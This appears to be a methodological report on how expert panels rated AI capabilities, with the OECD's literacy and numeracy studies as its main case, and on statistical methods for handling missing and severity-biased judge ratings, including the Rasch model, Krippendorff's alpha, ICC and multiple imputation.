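To turn the marks into a score, the OECD treated each question as a vote and then calculated the share of questions on which AI won. OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* counts the votes in three ways:

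- **Yes or No:** 75% and 100% count as Yes, 0% and 25% as No, and "Maybe" drops out.
- **Weighted:** a 75% counts as three-quarters of a Yes and a 25% as three-quarters of a No. "Maybe" still drops out.
- **Weighted with Maybe:** each "Maybe" also counts as half a Yes.

The choice of method hardly changed the main result. OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* puts AI's score at 80, 81 or 83% in literacy and 66, 67 or 73% in numeracy, depending on the method. An average adult would score 50% and 57% respectively. But the number of questions on which the experts agreed depended heavily on the method and on the size of the majority required. For numeracy, the table covers fifteen experts, including four specialists who joined later.

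| Majority required | Counting method | Literacy, of 57 | Numeracy, of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Yes or No | 54 | 53 |
| More than half | Weighted | 53 | 42 |
| More than half | Weighted with Maybe | 54 | 48 |
| Two-thirds | Yes or No | 48 | 18 |
| Two-thirds | Weighted | 30 | 3 |
| Two-thirds | Weighted with Maybe | 42 | 8 |

The figure of 3 makes the numeracy panel look even more divided than it was, because the weighted count measures confidence as well as agreement. The OECD appears to divide the weighted votes by the number of experts who voted, since the totals could hardly fall so far otherwise. If ten of twelve experts choose 75% and two choose 0%, the Yes side gets 7.5 votes out of 12, or 62.5%, and misses the two-thirds mark although five in six experts agree.

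The figure of 53, on the other hand, greatly overstates how much the experts agreed. In a Yes or No vote, one side always has a majority unless there is a tie, which can happen only when an even number of people vote. If every expert who took a side on a numeracy question had tossed a coin instead, they would have reached a simple majority on about 51 of the 56 questions and a two-thirds majority on about 15. The real panel reached 53 and 18. In literacy, the panel reached a two-thirds majority on 48 questions, compared with about 21 expected from coin tosses.

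The average majority also exceeded chance by more in literacy than in numeracy. It was 78% in literacy, where coin tosses would have given about 64%, and 62% in numeracy, where they would have given about 61%.

Five of the fifteen numeracy experts gave average marks between 0 and 20%, and four gave averages between 80 and 100%. Each of these nine gave much the same verdict on question after question. Their votes largely cancelled out, so the other six decided the result, often by a single vote. By the Yes-or-No count, AI could solve 67% of the easiest questions, 75% at Level 2, 63% at Level 3 and 40% of the hardest. Oddly, it was rated higher at Level 2 than on the easiest questions.

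Most of this disagreement was a difference in strictness. An expert who says No to nearly everything reveals little about which questions are harder for AI. The experts were also surer of themselves in numeracy, where they disagreed more. "Maybe" and "Don't know" made up only 12% of their answers there, compared with 20% in literacy.

### One question, two readings

The discussion showed that the experts had split because some judged whether a system built for these particular questions could solve them, while others judged whether a general system could handle the whole range of such problems, including ones not on the test. The instructions specified one system per subject but not how general it should be.

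One numeracy question shows a salesperson's travel log and asks for the amount due for the last trip. Solving it takes a simple formula with a rate per mile and a fixed daily allowance. Experts who gave high marks argued that a system could learn to read such tables from enough similar examples. Those who gave low marks accepted that this question might be solvable, but doubted that anyone could combine solutions to all the different questions in a single system.

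The same split affected some literacy questions. One shows two bar charts of ten countries and asks which two countries have values in a certain range. The experts all agreed that charts were difficult for AI. The optimists thought a year of training on similar charts would be enough, while the pessimists said that a general system able to read charts, pictures and text needed a breakthrough that such a budget could not produce. Experts also disagreed about whether a system could answer by matching words in the question to words in the text or had to understand what it read.

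Literacy was less affected because its questions were less varied and closer to what AI researchers were already working on. The experts knew the standard AI reading comprehension tests and could base their ratings on published results. They had less research to go on for the numeracy questions.

The two camps largely agreed on the facts. Both accepted that a collection of narrow programs could pass the numeracy test and that no existing AI had general mathematical ability, but one expert could express this shared belief as 100% and another as 0%. As with the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers, separate questions would have helped. If the OECD had asked once about a system built for the test and once about a general one, any remaining disagreement would have been about what AI can do.

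The OECD instead rewrote the instructions. The new version described in more detail the skills the test measures, gave nine example questions and asked each expert to outline one system that could take the whole numeracy test. In September 2022, four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI marked the questions under these instructions. One gave very low marks, one gave mostly high marks, and two were in between.

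The specialists said that the task was clear, and the variety of questions no longer caused trouble. This time they disagreed about how to apply the allowance for preparation. Research on AI and mathematics had sped up since the first round, with a new benchmark of competition problems and language models trained for quantitative work, such as Google's Minerva. Three of the four specialists reasoned that AI was so close to solving the test that a year's engineering would probably be enough. The fourth rated AI as it was that month, although he too expected it to succeed within a year. The allowance was meant to make the question precise but had become another source of ambiguity, and the OECD concluded that it needed a shorter time frame.

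As a group, the four specialists gave results similar to those of the original eleven. The OECD infers that neither the new instructions nor the specialists' expertise had much effect, but four people are too few to support that conclusion. The instructions, the expertise and the state of AI all changed between the two rounds, and their effects may have offset one another.

### What a change of panel does to a trend

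To measure how fast AI was improving, the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* recounts the 2016 marks by majority vote so that the two years can be compared. In literacy, AI's score rose from 55% to 80%, which fits the arrival of large language models in 2018. The change in panel members does not explain the rise, since the six experts who took part both times raised AI's score even more, from 48% to 85%. The OECD calls the rise in all the experts' average marks significant, but the p-value is 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. For the six experts who took part both times, it is 0.05.

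AI's numeracy score fell by 14 percentage points, from about 80% in 2016 to 66% in 2021. The OECD calls this result implausible, since AI is unlikely to have become worse at arithmetic. Among the six experts who served on both panels, the score rose at every level of difficulty. A rough calculation from the results at each level puts their overall score at 59% in 2016 and 86% in 2021. The full panel's score fell because the five experts who left after 2016 had rated AI higher than these six did, and the nine who joined later rated it lower.

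Keeping the same experts did not solve everything, as their average marks for numeracy show.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Arthur Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Average | 58% | 67% |

Rus explained that he had assumed a much more general system the second time. Without him, the average would have risen from 56% to 80%, so his new reading of the task removed about two-thirds of the increase. The majority vote shows a larger rise than the average because a single dissenter can lower an average substantially but has only one vote.

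The OECD suggests that the fall may also have occurred because experts in 2016 had too little research to go on and overestimated AI. In 2016, about half the numeracy questions received three or more unsure answers, compared with 18% in 2021. From the discussions, the OECD concludes that AI's numeracy probably changed little over the five years. The project's results can therefore be read as a fall, a rise or almost no change, depending on which experts are included and whether one uses their ratings or their discussions.

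An organiser who has to replace some judges can publish the trend for the returning judges beside the trend for the full panel. If the two differ, as they did in numeracy, the change in score between the full panels does not measure progress. It would also help to have every member of the new panel score the AI of five years earlier. The same people would then score both the old and the new AI with the same reading of the task, although hindsight would affect their scores for the old one.

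### The forecasts for 2026

In 2021 the eleven experts also predicted what AI would be able to do in five years, a period familiar to them from grant applications. The majority expected AI to succeed on every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. The four specialists, who each gave a single forecast for the whole numeracy test, also expected it to succeed. The experts had disagreed about what AI could do in 2021 but agreed on these forecasts, perhaps because they thought general systems would have caught up with narrow ones by 2026.

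The forecasts from the 2016 pilot were more cautious. Baret and colleagues say the pilot asked about the next five years as well as longer periods, but the OECD compares later forecasts with the pilot's ten-year forecasts, which look ahead to 2026. These come from only three of the eleven experts, Davis, Forbus and Graesser. They expected AI to solve 91% of Level 3 literacy questions and 80% of the harder ones. In numeracy, they expected it to solve 86% of Level 3 questions and 40% of the harder ones.

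The 40% figure is another example of how changing the panel can change the result. It comes from the three forecasters, who had been the panel's greatest sceptics about numeracy from the start. The full panel thought that AI could already solve about 75% of the hardest numeracy questions in 2016, so putting the two figures on one chart would make AI appear to lose nearly half its ability in ten years.

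The closest check on these forecasts comes from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. Its questions only resemble those for adults, so the comparison is loose. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* found that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved 35% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in November 2022. GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, and students solved 51% on average. In reading, GPT-3.5 solved 73% of the questions, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*.

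The 2021 panel's score of 80% for literacy looks reasonable beside these results, but its 66% for numeracy looks too high. The specialists' expectation that AI would master numeracy within a year of September 2022 also looks early. The optimists could reply that nobody had met the condition of spending a year and a million dollars adapting GPT-3.5 to the test, but that reply could defend almost any score.

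By late 2025, general models had done what the narrow systems of 2021 were supposed to do. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested two models on 25 multiple-choice PISA questions, 11 in mathematics and 14 in reading, in 43 languages. At their highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.6% correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 95.7%. Nine of the 25 questions were at the two highest levels of difficulty. Even if every mistake were on those nine, each model would have answered at least 88% of them correctly.

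The forecast that AI would solve everything by 2026 was therefore nearly right for text questions, and the sceptics' figure of 40% for hard numeracy was far too low. However, the 25 questions are public, so some may have been in the models' training data, and none requires an image. *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) tested models on PISA questions with images and found high error rates in spatial and geometric reasoning. Many of the adult numeracy questions also use images, so the text results alone cannot confirm the forecast for them.

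### From marks to benchmarks

The OECD considered whether a larger panel would do better. For a study of PISA science questions in 2022, it approached 170 experienced computer scientists, of whom 44 replied and 18 finished the survey. Another 15 responses came from graduate students, who each received EUR 250. The researchers had randomly assigned the experienced experts different rewards. More than half of those offered EUR 800 completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report. Baret and colleagues conclude that a smaller group gives similar overall results and that repeating a large survey every few years would be very difficult, if possible at all.

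The OECD also had twelve experts rate AI on 13 practical tasks from occupational examinations in July 2022, such as moving a paralysed patient or designing a new lid for a container (Staneva, *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*). Two months later, it repeated the exercise and asked about the separate abilities that each task required, hoping that experts would think less about the workplace and more about the technology.

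None of this produced enough agreement. Kappa was generally low across the studies, and Baret and colleagues report that the project "could not get adequate agreement in experts' quantitative judgements", although the experts could usually agree in words when they talked. The disagreement came partly from the wording of the task and partly from differences in what the experts knew. A specialist in language may not have heard of the latest results in computer vision, and nobody can follow thousands of benchmarks.

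The experts had been relying on benchmark results for their ratings, so the OECD decided to use those results directly. This removes one chance for people to misread the question, but the OECD again faces the gaps in benchmarks that led it to consult experts, and someone still has to decide what a high score means.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators of 2025 combine benchmarks with expert judgement. They rate AI in nine areas, including language, creativity and handling objects, on scales from 1 to 5, where 5 means full human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists helped write the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Experts also judge whether a benchmark measures what its makers intend, and they estimate the level themselves where no good test exists.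 The published ratings place AI at Level 2 or 3 on every scale as of November 2024.

This method makes better use of experts than collecting 113 separate votes on a hypothetical machine. A written description of each level gives them a common standard, and they can argue about published evidence. But their own estimates matter most in areas such as social interaction and creativity, where those estimates can't be checked against a benchmark. The OECD does not report how closely the experts agreed on those estimates, so readers cannot tell whether the earlier disagreement has disappeared or the experts only settled it in discussion.

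For 2026, the OECD planned a monthly survey of experts, modelled on a panel of economists at the University of Chicago, to cover abilities that public benchmarks miss. It also planned a workshop on new tests for those abilities, with development of the tests to begin in 2027. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists two priorities for the year, keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to tasks at work, but does not mention the survey. If the survey goes ahead, each statement put to the experts will have to specify how general the system should be, whether it must already exist and how much adaptation is allowed.

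OECD (2026) compares AI's level in each of the nine areas with the level that an occupation requires, and combines the gaps into a new index. A small gap means that AI is close to what the job demands, as in routine office work. If the experts misjudge AI's level in an area, the error affects the gap for every occupation that depends on that ability.

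## What should be done when some judges did not rate some systems?

An OECD expert who answered "Don't know" left an empty cell in the rating table, and many panels have far more gaps than the OECD's. If the organiser averages the remaining marks, a system can score higher because the strictest judge skipped it. A better method estimates each judge's severity from the systems that several judges marked, and adjusts the scores for it. This works only if the judges rated enough of the same systems, and it can't recover opinions that judges didn't give.

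### Why cells are empty

Organisers plan some gaps because judges don't have time to mark everything. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno, 2021) analyses a student paper competition in which 63 judges each marked only three to five of the 58 papers. Other gaps come from the judges. A language specialist may skip questions about images, a former employee of a company may decline to grade it, and a tired judge may stop before the end. Some judges look at an item and decide that they don't know how to rate it.

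The analysis depends on whether missing ratings are related to the scores the judges would have given. The statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three cases in 1976.

Ratings are "missing completely at random" if the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on any of the ratings, including the missing ones. This is the case when an organiser randomly assigns judges to systems. The remaining ratings are then a fair sample, although one system may still get stricter judges than another by chance.

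Ratings are "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on things the analyst can see. The name is confusing because the gaps need not be random in the everyday sense. For example, the organiser might send the newest systems to the judges who were most lenient in the first round. The analyst can allow for this because the table shows who rated what and how leniently.

Marks are "missing not at random" if the gaps depend on the unseen marks. For example, a judge might leave a cell blank rather than offend the developer by giving a 1. You can't detect this from the remaining marks, because another panel with the same visible marks might have withheld 5s instead.

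The reason a mark is missing doesn't always show which case applies. If a tired judge stops halfway through a randomly ordered list, the missing marks are probably harmless. But if every judge works through the same alphabetical list, the last few systems lose most of their marks, and their scores come only from the judges who kept going longest. "Don't know" is the most worrying answer, because judges often give it when a developer has published little about a system, and developers may publish least where their systems are weakest.

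When a former employee doesn't rate a system because of a conflict of interest, the organiser doesn't want that judge's mark, so there is no need to estimate it. But the judge's strictness still affects the comparison, because the judge rated every system except this one.

### Three judges and three gaps

Systems P, Q and R illustrate what each treatment does. With all nine marks, their averages were 4, 3 and 2, and every judge gave P one point more than Q. Suppose judge A did not mark P, and judges B and C did not mark Q.

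| System | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average of marks present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Q | 4 | – | – | 4.0 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

Q now comes first, because only the most lenient judge marked it. There are several common ways to deal with the gaps.

| Treatment | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the marks present | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Drop systems with a gap | – | – | 2.0 |
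| Fill each gap with the system's average | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Fill each gap with the judge's average | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Estimate system and judge effects together | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Dropping incomplete rows removes two of the three systems. Filling a gap with the system's own average leaves that average unchanged but makes the table look complete, so a reader may think that three judges rated Q.

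Filling a gap with the judge's average gets the order right but halves P's lead. Judge A gave Q a 4 and R a 3, so P's missing rating becomes 3.5. This assumes that P is about as good as Q and R, when it is better than both. The method allows for how severe each judge is but pulls very good and very bad systems towards the middle.

The last row uses the item-and-judge-effects model. It is the earlier formula for a mark, with the judge's particular views and chance combined into one error term:

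xᵢⱼ = μ + qᵢ + sⱼ + error

A computer finds the values that minimize the sum of squared errors over only the filled cells. To fix the zero points, it makes the qualities and the severities each sum to zero.

The table is small enough to do this by hand. Judges A, B and C gave R marks of 3, 2 and 1, so A marks one point above B and two above C. B and C both put P two points above R, and A puts Q one point above R, so P is one point better than Q. The model would fill the gaps with a 5 from A for P, a 3 from B for Q and a 2 from C for Q, which are the marks that were removed.

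Real judges are less consistent than this example assumes. No judge marked both P and Q, so the two can be compared only through the marks given to R. If judge A had given R a 2 instead of a 3, P and Q would have tied.

Suppose each mark also contains random error with a standard deviation of half a point. With all nine marks, P's lead over Q has a standard error of 0.41 points, and the panel puts the two in the right order 99% of the time. With three marks missing, the corrected lead has a standard error of 0.87 points, and the order is right 88% of the time. The raw averages would give the right order only 21% of the time.

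### When correction adds more noise than it removes

An analyst who corrects for severity has to estimate it from the same noisy marks. If the judges hardly differ in severity, the correction can do more harm than good. In the table with three gaps, the error variance of P's lead over Q is

raw averages: 1.5 × (severity variance + error variance)

corrected scores: 3 × error variance

The correction therefore improves the scores only if the judges' severities vary more than the errors in single marks. The general severity of the physicians who judged HealthBench answers explained just 2.4% of the variance, so a full correction would probably make the scores worse on a small panel of similar physicians. When judges rate more systems in common, their severity is easier to estimate, so smaller differences in severity are enough for the correction to help.

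A random-effects model is a compromise that treats the judges' severities as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. It then shrinks each judge's correction by an amount that depends on that width and on how many marks the judge gave. A judge who gave two marks therefore gets a smaller correction than one who gave fifty and looks equally strict. If the estimated width is zero, the model makes no correction. With only three judges, however, the estimate of the width is very uncertain.

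### Connected and disconnected tables

Correcting for severity requires a connected design. One can check this by drawing a dot for each judge and each system, and a line between judge and system for each mark. The design is connected if every dot can be reached from every other along the lines. The design in the table above is connected, because lines join A to R, R to B and C, and both B and C to P.

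Without B's and C's marks for R, the table falls apart:

| System | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 4 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | – | – |
| R | 3 | – | – |

Judge A and systems Q and R now form one group, and judges B and C and system P form another, with no ratings linking the two. P may be excellent and its two judges fairly strict, or P may be poor and its judges very lenient. If the analyst lowers the estimate of P's quality by two points and makes B and C two points more lenient, the model fits exactly as well as before.

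Software may still print a ranking when the ratings split into groups that share no judges or systems. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the rating-analysis program Facets, warns that in this case the program reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions. Facets lists the groups it finds, and only scores within the same group are directly comparable.

A connected table of n systems and m judges needs at least n + m − 1 marks, which is 5 for three systems and three judges. With exactly that many, the model always fits perfectly, so the fit can't be used to test it. The table with three gaps has six marks, and the extra one allows a single test, which is whether judges B and C agree on the difference between P and R.

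How an organiser divides the ratings among judges can matter more than the total number of ratings. Suppose four judges each rate two of four systems, P, Q, R and S, with the same half-point error as before.

| | Two separate teams | A ring |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A marks | P, Q | P, Q |
| Judge B marks | P, Q | Q, R |
| Judge C marks | R, S | R, S |
| Judge D marks | R, S | S, P |
| Standard error, P against Q | 0.50 | 0.61 |
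| Standard error, P against R | No correction possible | 0.71 |

Both designs take eight marks. The ring compares P with Q a little less precisely, but it can also compare P with R.

Another way to connect judges is to have them all mark a few shared items. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* describes this for the Test of Spoken English, in which pairs of judges otherwise had very few candidates in common. Every judge marked six benchmark recordings as well as a normal workload. Similarly, a panel that scores AI systems could have every judge mark a handful of old answers of clearly different quality.

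If the marking is over, the analyst can connect the separate groups of judges and systems only by making an assumption. The analyst can assume that the teams of judges are equally strict on average, so that any difference in marks reflects the systems, or that the teams received equally good systems, so that any difference reflects the judges. The second assumption is reasonable if systems were assigned to teams by lot, but not if one team marked the leading systems and another the rest. Winsteps recommends trying both assumptions, which at least shows how much the results depend on the choice.

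### The many-facet Rasch model

The item-and-judge-effects model assumes that going from 4 to 5 is as easy as going from 2 to 3, and it can predict a 6 on a five-point scale. The many-facet Rasch model avoids both problems. It extends Georg Rasch's model for test questions to include other influences on a mark, called facets, such as the judge.

The model describes each step up the scale separately. For a mark of k rather than k − 1,

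log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = θᵢ − δ꜀ − ρⱼ − τₖ

Here θᵢ is the quality of item i, δ꜀ is how hard it is to score well in category c, ρⱼ is the severity of judge j (positive for a strict judge), and the threshold τₖ is the difficulty of step k. The result is in logits. At 0 logits the two marks are equally likely, and at 1 logit the higher mark is 2.7 times as likely as the lower one.

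Suppose the category difficulty is 0 and the four thresholds on a five-point scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A judge of severity 0 rates a system of quality 1. The log-odds for the four steps are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the judge is more likely to give a 4 than a 3, but less likely to give a 5 than a 4. The probabilities are 26% for a 3, 42% for a 4 and 26% for a 5, and the average rating is 3.87. A judge of severity 1 would give the same system 3.00 on average.

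For a system of quality 3, the two judges' averages are 4.79 and 4.48. The same difference in severity lowers a mid-quality system's average by 0.87 points but an excellent system's by only 0.31, because even a strict judge gives an excellent system mostly 4s and 5s. A fixed correction in points would overcorrect near the top of the scale.

To estimate the values, the program starts from rough guesses and computes the expected mark for every filled cell. If a judge's actual marks add up to less than the expected total, the program raises that judge's severity. It adjusts the systems, categories and thresholds in the same way, and repeats the process until the actual and expected totals match. It leaves empty cells out of both totals. Facets also reports a "fair average" for each item, the mark expected from a judge of average severity, which is easier to read than logits.

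This model has stricter requirements for connections than the simpler one. If every judge gives a system a 5, the model has no finite best estimate of that system's quality, because a higher value always makes those ratings more likely. If half the systems get only 4s and 5s and the other half get only 1s and 2s, the model also can't estimate the distance between the two halves, even if every judge rated every system.

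To check how well the model fits each judge's marks, the analyst subtracts the expected mark from each actual mark and divides by the standard deviation that the model predicts. The average of the squares of these residuals is called outfit. Infit is a weighted version that gives less weight to unexpected marks on very easy or very hard items. Both should be near 1. A value well above 1 means that the judge's marks are more erratic than the model predicts, and correcting for severity will not make them trustworthy. A value well below 1 means that the marks vary less than expected, for instance because the judge avoids both ends of the scale.

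The thresholds should also be checked to make sure they rise, so that a 5 takes more quality than a 4. If they don't, at least one mark is never the most likely, whatever the item's quality, and the scale has more levels than the judges can use. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found that when nine language models marked social media comments for hatefulness, the thresholds for questions about violence, dehumanisation and genocide were out of order. Krippendorff's alpha for violence was still 0.76, so a fairly high alpha doesn't prove that the judges used the levels as intended. The usual remedy is to merge levels. The developers of the original scale had done this with people's answers to the genocide question, reducing five levels to two.

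Newer models drop the assumption that judges differ only in severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also lets them differ in how sharply they separate good from bad and in how much their biases vary between the people they rate. In its worked example, the judge who separated good from bad least sharply also had biases that varied nearly three times as much as any other judge's. Such models need more marks per judge than a panel of seven experts rating a dozen systems can provide. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more broadly about item response theory, a family of methods closely related to the Rasch model. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, they note that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which its standard models were designed.

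### What the model has done to AI ratings

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the many-facet model to OpenAI's data on news summaries. Fifteen trained judges had scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models, on a 1-to-7 scale in four categories. Many summaries had only one judge. A model called T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores had misrepresented the systems, some of which looked better because their judges were lenient.

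Their design makes that conclusion doubtful. Most judges marked all 19 summaries of each article they received, so a strict judge lowered every system's marks about equally and should have had little effect on the ranking. They also fitted the model to each system separately, because they could not estimate a joint model. Each fit sets its own zero point, so the corrected scores of different systems may not be comparable, and this alone could have changed the order. They call their results a proof of concept, and the evidence is too weak to justify replacing a raw ranking with a corrected one.

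Correction is easier to justify when judges differ greatly in severity and have a common reference. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models mark 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human marks were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. Calibrating each model on 30 to 100 essays with human marks removed most of the error that calibration can remove. In the worst case, it cut the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. The models still disagreed about particular essays.

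Ratings from well-trained people may need much less correction. On a set of English essays, Sunkavalli's AI judges were spread over 15 to 33% of the scale, but two trained people differed by about 1%.

Differences in severity do not explain all the disagreement between human and AI judges. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the statistical model separately to the marks that eight people and 17 AI models gave to the same 1,600 summaries. The two sets of quality scores, corrected for severity, had a correlation of 0.37. They also measured how far the marks for each summary in each category differed from the statistical model's predictions, as a sign of how hard that judgment was. On this measure, the correlation between people and AI models was only 0.15. The AI models had particular trouble judging whether a summary was consistent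 with its source, while people had more trouble with coherence. Filling gaps in a human table with AI marks, even corrected ones, will often be riskiest where a person would have found the judgment easy.

### When correction erases a real difference in standards

Every correction assumes that a strict judge sees the same quality as the others but gives it a lower number. The marks alone can't prove this. In the worked example, the model treats A as lenient because A gave R a 3 while B and C gave it a 2 and a 1. But A may mark by the same standard as the others and have noticed a merit in R that they missed. If so, A's 4 for Q needs no correction, and Q might deserve its lead. With only one shared system, a judge's general severity or leniency can't be distinguished from their opinion of that system. With five or six, the two become easier to tell apart, because severity or leniency affects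 the marks for all of them.

Judges' own rankings can help distinguish strict marking from real disagreement. In the student paper competition, one judge gave a paper 4.5 out of 10 for its contribution to the field but ranked it first among the papers that judge had read. Another gave the same paper a 6 and ranked it second. Those marks differ at least partly because the judges used the scale differently. A different paper got a 2 from one judge and a 7 or an 8 from four others. The judge who gave it a 2 also ranked it fifth, which was last because no judge read more than five papers. Strictness alone would not have put it last, so a severity correction should leave some of that disagreement in place, and the organiser should ask the judge to explain the mark.

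For a ranking, it usually makes sense to correct for a judge's severity, even if it reflects a considered standard. Otherwise, a system loses points because it happened to get a demanding judge. With a pass mark, however, the correction can change whether an answer passes. Psychiatrist C gave many 2s for boundaries, mostly because the answers didn't say they came from an AI. Raising those marks to the panel's average would change C's verdict from inadequate to acceptable. If the rubric requires that statement, C is right and the other judges' marks need correcting. If it doesn't, the organiser has to decide what it should require.

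A judge may be strict in one category and lenient in another, as C was on harm, so the analyst should estimate severity separately for each category. Specialists may also give low marks in their own field because they notice more faults. If a security specialist and three generalists all mark one system, and only the specialist finds a serious flaw, the model will attribute the low mark to severity and raise the specialist's marks for every other system, including those with the same flaw.

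### Agreement and reliability in a table with gaps

Krippendorff's alpha is popular for incomplete tables because it can be calculated without filling in the missing marks. But the analyst must first remove items with fewer than two marks, as Real Statistics' *Krippendorff's Alpha Basic Concepts* notes. This removes Q from the table with three gaps. P has marks of 4 and 3, with a squared difference of 1. R has marks of 3, 2 and 1, whose squared differences average 2. Alpha weights each item by its number of marks, so the observed disagreement is (2 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 5 = 1.6. The squared differences between all pairs of the five remaining marks average 2.6, so alpha is 1 − 1.6/2.6 = 0.38.

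That is close to the 0.33 for the full table, but it leaves out Q, the system with the highest raw average. Alpha will overstate agreement if judges tend to skip the items on which they would have disagreed. Organisers should report how many items they excluded and whether those items resembled the rest.

The consistency version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) leaves severity out, but when judges skip items, part of it comes back as error. In their guidelines on the ICC, ten Hove and colleagues give the reliability of an average for ranking purposes as

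V(item) / [V(item) + q × V(judge) + V(rest)/k̂]

Here k̂ is the harmonic mean of the number of judges per item, which gives extra weight to items with few judges. The factor q measures how little the items' judges overlap. It is 0 if every item has the same judges and 1/k̂ if no two items share a judge:

q = 1/k̂ − average over all pairs of items of [judges shared / (judges of one item × judges of the other)]

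In the worked example, P has two judges, Q has one and R has three. The harmonic mean is 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1/3) = 1.64, compared with an ordinary mean of 2. P and Q share no judges, P and R share two, and Q and R share one, so the average overlap is (0 + 2/6 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.22 and q is 1/1.64 − 0.22 = 0.39. The variance is 1 for systems, 1 for judges and 0 for the rest. The gaps therefore reduce the reliability of the raw averages from 1 to 1 / (1 + 0.39) = 0.72.

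Calculating this requires the variances, which can't be estimated from a table with gaps using the usual formulas based on mean squares. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) tested the alternatives on 48,000 simulated tables. Each table had 30 or 200 items and a pool of 3, 5 or 10 judges. Two or three judges marked each item, which left 0 to 80% of the cells empty. All the gaps were planned and random.

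The best method fits a random-effects model by maximum likelihood, which chooses the variances that make the observed marks most probable. It estimated agreement and consistency accurately in every condition, took a few seconds and almost never failed. A model that treats each judge as a separate variable overestimated consistency when 80% of the ratings were missing. A traditional analysis that ignores which judge gave which mark estimated agreement accurately but systematically underestimated consistency, because it can't separate a judge's severity from other error.

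The confidence intervals were less dependable than the estimates, and those for agreement contained the true value less often when the pool of judges was small. The simulated marks were continuous and followed a bell curve. An expert panel that gives eight companies whole-number marks has far fewer items and coarser marks than any table in the simulation.

The same paper reanalysed marks for 29 student clinicians. Only two of the six judges had assessed each student, so two-thirds of the possible marks were missing. For a single judge, agreement was 0.72 and consistency was 0.82. For the average of two judges, the reliability of the ranking was 0.85. The published variances imply that it would have been 0.90 if the same two judges had assessed everyone, so sharing the work among six people lowered reliability only modestly.

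In *Factors Affecting Efficiency of Interrater Reliability Estimates from Planned Missing Data Designs*, Jorgensen, van der Ark and ten Hove left 83 to 99% of the cells empty. With a fixed total of 384 ratings, the estimated ICC was still nearly unbiased. Its interval was slightly narrower with two or four judges per item (0.20 wide on average) than with eight (0.23), because smaller teams allowed the same number of ratings to cover more items. Overlap between teams made no substantial difference.

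That last result holds only for estimating reliability, where every team provides some evidence of how much judges differ in general. Ranking all the systems requires knowing whether one team was stricter than another, and ratings from separate teams can't show this. An organiser who copies such a design from a reliability study may end up with a precise ICC but a ranking that can't be corrected for differences in strictness between teams.

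### Filling the gaps many times

Filling each gap with one best guess and then treating the table as complete makes the results look more precise than they are. In the worked example, the guesses are right on average, but the standard error of P's lead over Q would be 0.41 instead of 0.87. Rubin's multiple imputation avoids this by filling the gaps several times with different plausible marks.

The analyst fits a model to the existing marks. The computer then draws plausible values for the systems' qualities and the judges' severities, allowing for the uncertainty in both. It uses these values to predict each missing mark and adds random error to each prediction, which gives one completed table. The analyst repeats the process to get several tables, computes the result of interest in each, and combines the answers.

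Suppose five completed tables put P ahead of Q by 1.9, 0.1, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.6 points. The average lead is 1.0. The variance between these five leads is 0.485, and the variance of the lead within any one complete table is 0.167. Rubin's formula for m tables is

total variance = within + (1 + 1/m) × between

which gives 0.167 + 1.2 × 0.485 = 0.75, or a standard error of 0.87. These five leads are invented to match the model's own answer, but with enough tables the two methods should agree closely whenever they use the same information.

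Multiple imputation is therefore useful mainly when the analyst has relevant information that the simple model leaves out. A judge's specialty or marks in other categories may help predict a missing mark and explain why it is missing. The method is also useful when later calculations require a complete table. Using many more than five tables takes little computation and makes the result depend less on random variation in the imputed marks. But the method usually assumes that the observed data explain why marks are missing. If judges withheld their lowest marks, the scores will be too high in every completed table.

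### Best and worst cases

An analyst can bound a system's average score without assuming why ratings are missing, by filling in the missing ratings first with the lowest possible rating and then with the highest.

| System | Marks missing | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 of 3 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Q | 2 of 3 | 2.00 | 4.67 |
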